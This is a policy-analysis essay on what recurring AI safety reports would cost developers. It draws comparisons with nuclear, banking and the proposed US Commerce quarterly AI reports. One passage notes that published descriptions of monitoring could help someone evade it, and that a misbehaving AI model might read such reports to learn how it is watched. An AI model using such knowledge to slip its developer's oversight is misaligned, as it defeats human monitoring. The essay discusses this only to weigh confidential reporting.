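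A researcher in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that a more concrete red line becomes "more decoupled" from the risk of runaway AI progress. This is close to Goodhart's original point. Bodkin and colleagues agree that it is hard to say what value of an automation metric would indicate too much risk, but they still want a firm limit. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part, work on it stops until they can.

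The audit would be a good check on the hypothetical developer that reached a 90% review rate by spending 13 minutes on each change. That developer's figure was accurate, but its staff might not have been able to say what the code did. However, the audit's pass mark depends on the auditor's judgement, and staff could rehearse for it.

Companies might also treat a minimum as a maximum. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could read their proposal as "a ceiling rather than a floor", and they reply that the list is incomplete and should grow. A company that publishes 100 pages might cut back to a ten-page form. The evidence so far suggests that a minimum would still do more good than harm. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company which adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the current median. Most companies have far more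 room to improve to meet a minimum than to cut back to one. A regulator could reduce the risk of cutbacks by requiring companies to explain why they stopped publishing any information.

Companies have good reasons to keep some facts secret. Charnock and colleagues point out that describing a monitoring system could help someone evade it, and that revealing a sharp rise in internal computing power could push competitors to speed up their research. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI model might read the published report and learn how its developer watches it. These are strong arguments against publishing everything, but weaker ones against telling a regulator in confidence.

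The proposals would mostly give summaries to the public and the remaining detail to regulators or trusted reviewers. For sensitive measures such as computing use, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide aggregates. A published average would hide individual companies' figures only if enough companies contributed to it. If only two did, each could work out the other's figure from its own, whereas each of five would learn only the average of the other four, so the regulator could safely publish more.

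## How much work recurring reports require

Confidential reporting protects companies' secrets, but it doesn't answer their other main objection, which is the work involved. US federal agencies have to estimate that work before they send out a form. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House's budget office for each collection of information, and has to say how much time it will take. The basic calculation is

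hours per year = respondents × reports per respondent per year × hours per report

### How the NRC arrived at 215 hours

The number of filers and the number of reports each files per year are usually easy to find. The hours each report takes require much more guesswork. For example, in its 2021 *Final Supporting Statement for Voluntary Reporting of Performance Indicators*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that 89 reactors would each file four reports a year and spend 215 hours on each. That makes 76,540 hours, or $21.4 million at $279 an hour. Record-keeping and disputes over the counting rules brought the total to 77,734 hours.

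The figure rose to 82,034 hours in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Collection* (2024), because the agency expected 94 reactors to report. The agency also raised the hourly cost to $300, according to its *Voluntary Reporting of Performance Indicators* (2024). Each reactor therefore needs about 870 hours a year, roughly half of one full-time job, costing about $260,000.

The NRC originally proposed an estimate of 200 hours per report. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, surveyed its members and replied that the estimate left out several kinds of work. The NRC accepted three of the objections and added five hours per report for each.

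One addition to the estimate was five hours per report for plants that install extra backup equipment, after which two specialists spend several days updating an industry database. Only about six plants a year do this. Across all reports, the addition comes to 1,780 hours a year, or almost 300 for each of those six plants, which seems high.

The NRC also seems to have allowed too little time for staff to work out whether a problem at a plant counts under the indicator's definition. The trade body said this could happen up to a dozen times a year at one station, with up to 20 hours of work on each position paper, followed by review meetings. The papers alone could take 240 hours a year, but the NRC added only 20 hours a year per reactor. It replied that not every site takes the same steps or the same time. That is fair, since the trade body was describing a bad year, but the NRC didn't show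 how it got from that argument to 20 hours.

The last five hours were for training data collectors, because many leave and the average station trains a new one twice a year. The official figure is therefore a negotiated round number. Nobody timed the work, but the figure is probably the right order of magnitude.

Precise definitions add work for developers, who must decide whether each ambiguous event counts towards a metric. In a free-text summary, they could describe the event in a sentence. In return, the reports take very little work to read. The NRC expects to spend only 152 hours a year on the indicator programme, 32 of them receiving and processing the data and 120 settling disputes. The plants spend about 540 hours for every hour the NRC spends. These figures exclude inspection, where the NRC spends most of its effort.

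### What the formula misses

The 215 hours cover only the work that the NRC's indicators add. Plants were already reporting similar data to an industry body and keeping records for other federal rules, so the estimate leaves out the work of creating that data. Apart from staff time, the only cost the NRC listed in 2021 was $120 a year for storing records. An AI developer might have to create the data first. If its software doesn't record who approved a code change and when, engineers have to build a system that does before anyone can calculate a review rate.

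Management and legal review can also take more time than one would expect from the form. Because the nuclear data has to be complete and accurate, most stations hold a meeting before filing where managers and site leaders challenge the figures. The NRC says its 215 hours include these meetings. An AI developer that could pay $1 million for a misleading statement would probably want its lawyers to read every report, and a vague definition would give them more to debate.

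The formula also values every hour at the same rate. Suppose a report takes 200 hours from the three people who maintain the monitors on a company's AI agents. At $300 an hour that is $60,000, but the company's real loss is the fixes those people would otherwise have made. That loss may be smaller than it looks, because counting the monitors' failures may help them discover why the monitors fail.

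Finally, the total hours can change even when the work per filer doesn't. American banks file a quarterly financial statement called the Call Report. The FDIC (2025), which supervises many of the smaller banks, cut its estimate of the total from 442,621 hours a year to 437,831 because 27 fewer banks were filing.

The table compares these estimates with one for an AI report that the US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024).

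| Report | Who files | How often | Hours per filing | Hours per year, all filers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear performance indicators | 94 reactors | Quarterly | 215 | 82,034 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Call Report, FDIC-supervised banks | 2,798 banks | Quarterly | About 39 | 437,831 | FDIC |
| Proposed federal AI report | Up to 15 companies | Quarterly | At least 83 | 5,000 | Federal Register |

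The hours per filing for banks and AI companies are averages, calculated by dividing the official total hours by the official number of filings. Individual companies can differ widely from these averages, just as European drug safety reports differ widely in length.

A bank can file its Call Report in a fifth of the time a reactor operator needs for its report, even though the bank's form is long, largely because the bank already has the numbers. FinPro (2026), a consultancy, found that most banks it surveyed had systems to produce the report and didn't consider it a large burden. Regulators had used the OCC's *Request for Information* to invite ideas for simplifying the report, with a deadline of 30 January 2026.

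FinPro also said that when regulators gave small banks a shorter form, the relief "was not significant" because most of the items removed had never applied to those banks. Shortening a form saves companies little time if the regulator removes only items they already left blank.

### What European banks spend on reporting

The European Banking Authority's *Study of the Cost of Compliance with Supervisory Reporting Requirements* (2021) estimated what reporting cost banks in the European Economic Area. The authority, which is the EU's banking regulator, sent voluntary questionnaires to all 4,687 banks, and 251 supplied overall cost figures. It grouped the banks by size, business model and country, and used the replies to estimate costs for all of them.

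The Authority estimated that reporting under the common European rules cost banks €5.5 billion a year, about 1.4% of their total operating costs, based on the median bank in each group. The estimate based on averages was €19.7 billion. The Authority preferred the medians because a few banks with very high costs can distort an average. It also warned that its estimates were probably too high, since banks with heavy costs had more reason to answer and some costs may have been counted twice.

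The total is therefore very uncertain, but the share spent on implementing changes to the requirements is much steadier. Using medians, banks spent €3.7 billion a year on routine reporting and €1.8 billion on implementing changes, so changes accounted for 33% of the cost. Using averages, they accounted for 31%.

When the banks rated what drove their costs, 91% said the complexity of the underlying rules made a high or medium-high contribution, and 90% said the same of the number and range of reporting requirements. The figure was 87.5% for too little time to implement major changes and 84% for the scale of the changes. The top ten factors all scored between 84% and 91%, so their exact order means little. Banks agreed less about reporting frequency and deadlines, and few complained about small changes such as an extra row in a table.

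If a regulator sets AI metrics and rewrites its template every quarter, companies will spend much of their time rebuilding their reports. The Authority planned to release changes once a year and give banks 12 months to implement them. That timetable would suit changes to the definition of a human review but would be too slow for a list of AI tests.

The Authority made 25 recommendations and estimated that together they could cut reporting costs by up to 15–24%, which would save small and simple banks €188–288 million a year. Simplifying the forms, including removing up to 7,000 data points, would cut these banks' reporting costs by up to 9–14%. Clearer instructions, more stable requirements and other improvements to how the Authority develops its rules would save up to 4.5–7%.

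These savings are forecasts based on expert judgement. The Authority had a mandate under EU law to find ways of cutting small banks' costs by 10–20%, so an estimate in that range isn't very surprising. Industry representatives agreed with the estimate in interviews, but they had also asked for many of the changes.

### Commerce's quarterly reports for AI developers

The US government came close to testing quarterly AI reports nationally. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the most powerful models. The department started in January 2024 by sending companies a mandatory survey, as Boak described in *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests*. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making the reports quarterly.

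The proposal covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used, or who acquired a very large computing cluster. It worked in two steps:

- Every quarter, the company emailed a notice of any such activity it planned over the next six months.
- BIS then sent detailed questions, and the company had 30 days to answer. The topics included safety test results, cybersecurity, and who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

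A company with no covered activity only had to confirm this, and after seven such quarters in a row it could stop reporting until that changed.

BIS estimated that all of this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15, each would spend 333 hours a year, or about 83 per quarter. With five, each would spend 250 hours per quarter, slightly more than reporting takes for a nuclear reactor. BIS didn't explain how it had arrived at 5,000. It also planned to send the detailed questions only after a company had filed its notice, so outsiders couldn't judge how long the answers would take.

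Industry groups objected mainly to how often reports would be due. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought BIS hadn't justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, called the operational burden significant and urged BIS to align its requirements with those of other countries. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that open-source projects, which often rely on informal contributors in several countries, weren't equipped to track ownership and security measures. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), however, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, asked BIS to broaden the quarterly reports so that they would give a truer picture of safety practices and tests.

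The cost argument is weak if BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours for the whole industry was even roughly right. At the NRC's rate of $300 an hour, that would cost $1.5 million. If the true figure were ten times higher, 15 companies would pay an average of $1 million each, or 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. BIS described all the companies it expected to cover as well-resourced technology firms. ITIF's concern would deserve more weight if training above the threshold became cheap, though BIS planned to update the threshold.

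SIIA's point about other countries is stronger, because large European banks listed requests from several authorities among their ten biggest cost drivers.

The Commerce Department hadn't issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

### Does most of the cost come at the start?

The Paperwork Reduction Act applies only to federal agencies, so it didn't oblige California or New York to estimate the hours for their quarterly summaries. Charnock and colleagues, whose proposed questions could fill those summaries, say their analysis doesn't cover the time, staff or money required. They expect most of the effort and expense to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Later reports should take comparatively little of either for companies that already write system cards and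 safety cases, because they can reuse that material.

This is plausible for some figures. The invented developer can calculate its 40% review rate in seconds once its software records every approval. Other figures need new work each time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that complex tests of AI agents are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing infrastructure, but they think the extra burden is small because developers already run such tests for new models.

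Recurring reports still took substantial work at nuclear plants and banks. Plants had been filing indicators for more than 20 years when the NRC settled on a figure of 215 hours per report, and new staff still needed training. European banks spent about twice as much on routine reporting as on implementing changes. Neither figure shows how much work it took to set up the first report, so set-up may still have been the largest single step. The systems AI developers report on also change much faster than a nuclear plant, which is some reason for caution about assuming that their later reports will take little work.

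### Three authorities, one report

Suppose a developer sends a report every quarter to California, New York and the EU's AI Office. (The EU's actual interval is usually six months, but a common quarterly schedule keeps the arithmetic simple.) All the following inputs are invented:

- collecting and checking the evidence takes 120 hours
- writing a full report takes 60 hours
- legal and management review takes 30 hours
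- with a common format, the developer writes one full report, plus a 25-hour annex for each authority.

The common report takes 210 hours and the three annexes take 75, so the developer spends 285 hours a quarter, or 1,140 a year. With three separate formats, it has to write and review three full reports, and the total depends on how much of the evidence work it has to repeat for the second and third authorities.

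| Evidence work repeated for each extra authority | Separate formats, hours per year | Common format, hours per year | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,560 | 1,140 | 420 (27%) |
| Half | 2,040 | 1,140 | 900 (44%) |
| All | 2,520 | 1,140 | 1,380 (55%) |

Writing one document instead of three saves 420 hours in every row. The other 960 hours saved in the last row come from collecting the evidence once, which the developer can do only if the authorities use the same definitions. If California counts brief looks as reviews, New York doesn't, and the AI Office wants reviews weighted by lines of code, the developer still has to count three times, even with shared headings. Its common report then takes 2,100 hours a year instead of 1,140, and the saving falls from 55% to 17%.

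Common definitions therefore save more work than a common layout. The saving in the first row also disappears if each annex takes 60 hours instead of 25, because the common format then takes 1,560 hours a year. A short common core would save very little work if authorities added everything else to their annexes.

The comparison also assumes that each authority would otherwise have imposed its own template. Today the developer can send California and New York the same free-text summary, which probably takes less work than any option in the table. A template will increase the work at first, and by much more if each authority designs its own. The European banking rules avoided some of this extra work by replacing many national forms with a common set, which mainly helped banks that, like most large AI developers, operated in several countries.

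### Small developers and quiet quarters

California and New York spare smaller companies through their $500 million revenue threshold. The most expensive case in the table, 2,520 hours, would cost $756,000 at $300 an hour. That is 0.15% of revenue for a company at the threshold, but almost 4% for one with $20 million in revenue.

However, revenue is a poor guide to both how dangerous a company's models are and whether it can afford to report on them. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would probably cost tens of millions of dollars or more, whatever the company earned the year before. A well-funded start-up with no products could use a very capable model internally without owing a quarterly summary.

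European bank regulators increase reporting requirements more gradually with a bank's size and complexity. Small and simple banks send about a tenth as many data points as large ones, and the Authority recommended a common core that larger banks would supplement. Reporting still makes up an average of 38% of small banks' compliance costs, compared with 24% for large banks. AI regulators could ask developers below the revenue threshold for a few core figures, such as the review rate and the number of internal models, and require the full report only from the largest companies. The short version would be worth having only if it left out the questions that take substantial work to answer, which the American banks' short form does not do.

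Companies of every size would benefit from filing shorter reports when little has changed. Delaney and colleagues proposed this idea, and Charnock and colleagues support it because it reduces the burden. How much work it saves depends on what the company still has to check.

The 210-hour report in the example takes 840 hours a year when filed quarterly. If nothing important changes in two of the four quarters, and the developer can confirm this in 40 hours each time, the total falls to 500 hours, a saving of 40%. If the developer still has to spend 120 hours collecting the evidence and 20 writing a short note in each of those two quarters, the total is 700 hours, a saving of only 17%.

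A regulator could require the figures every quarter and let the developer skip the long explanation when they are stable. This is safer than letting the developer report no change without collecting the figures, because the review rate, for example, might have fallen from 40% to 20% without anyone noticing. Software would gradually reduce the work of producing the figures, and lawyers and safety researchers would get back most of the time they spend on the reports.
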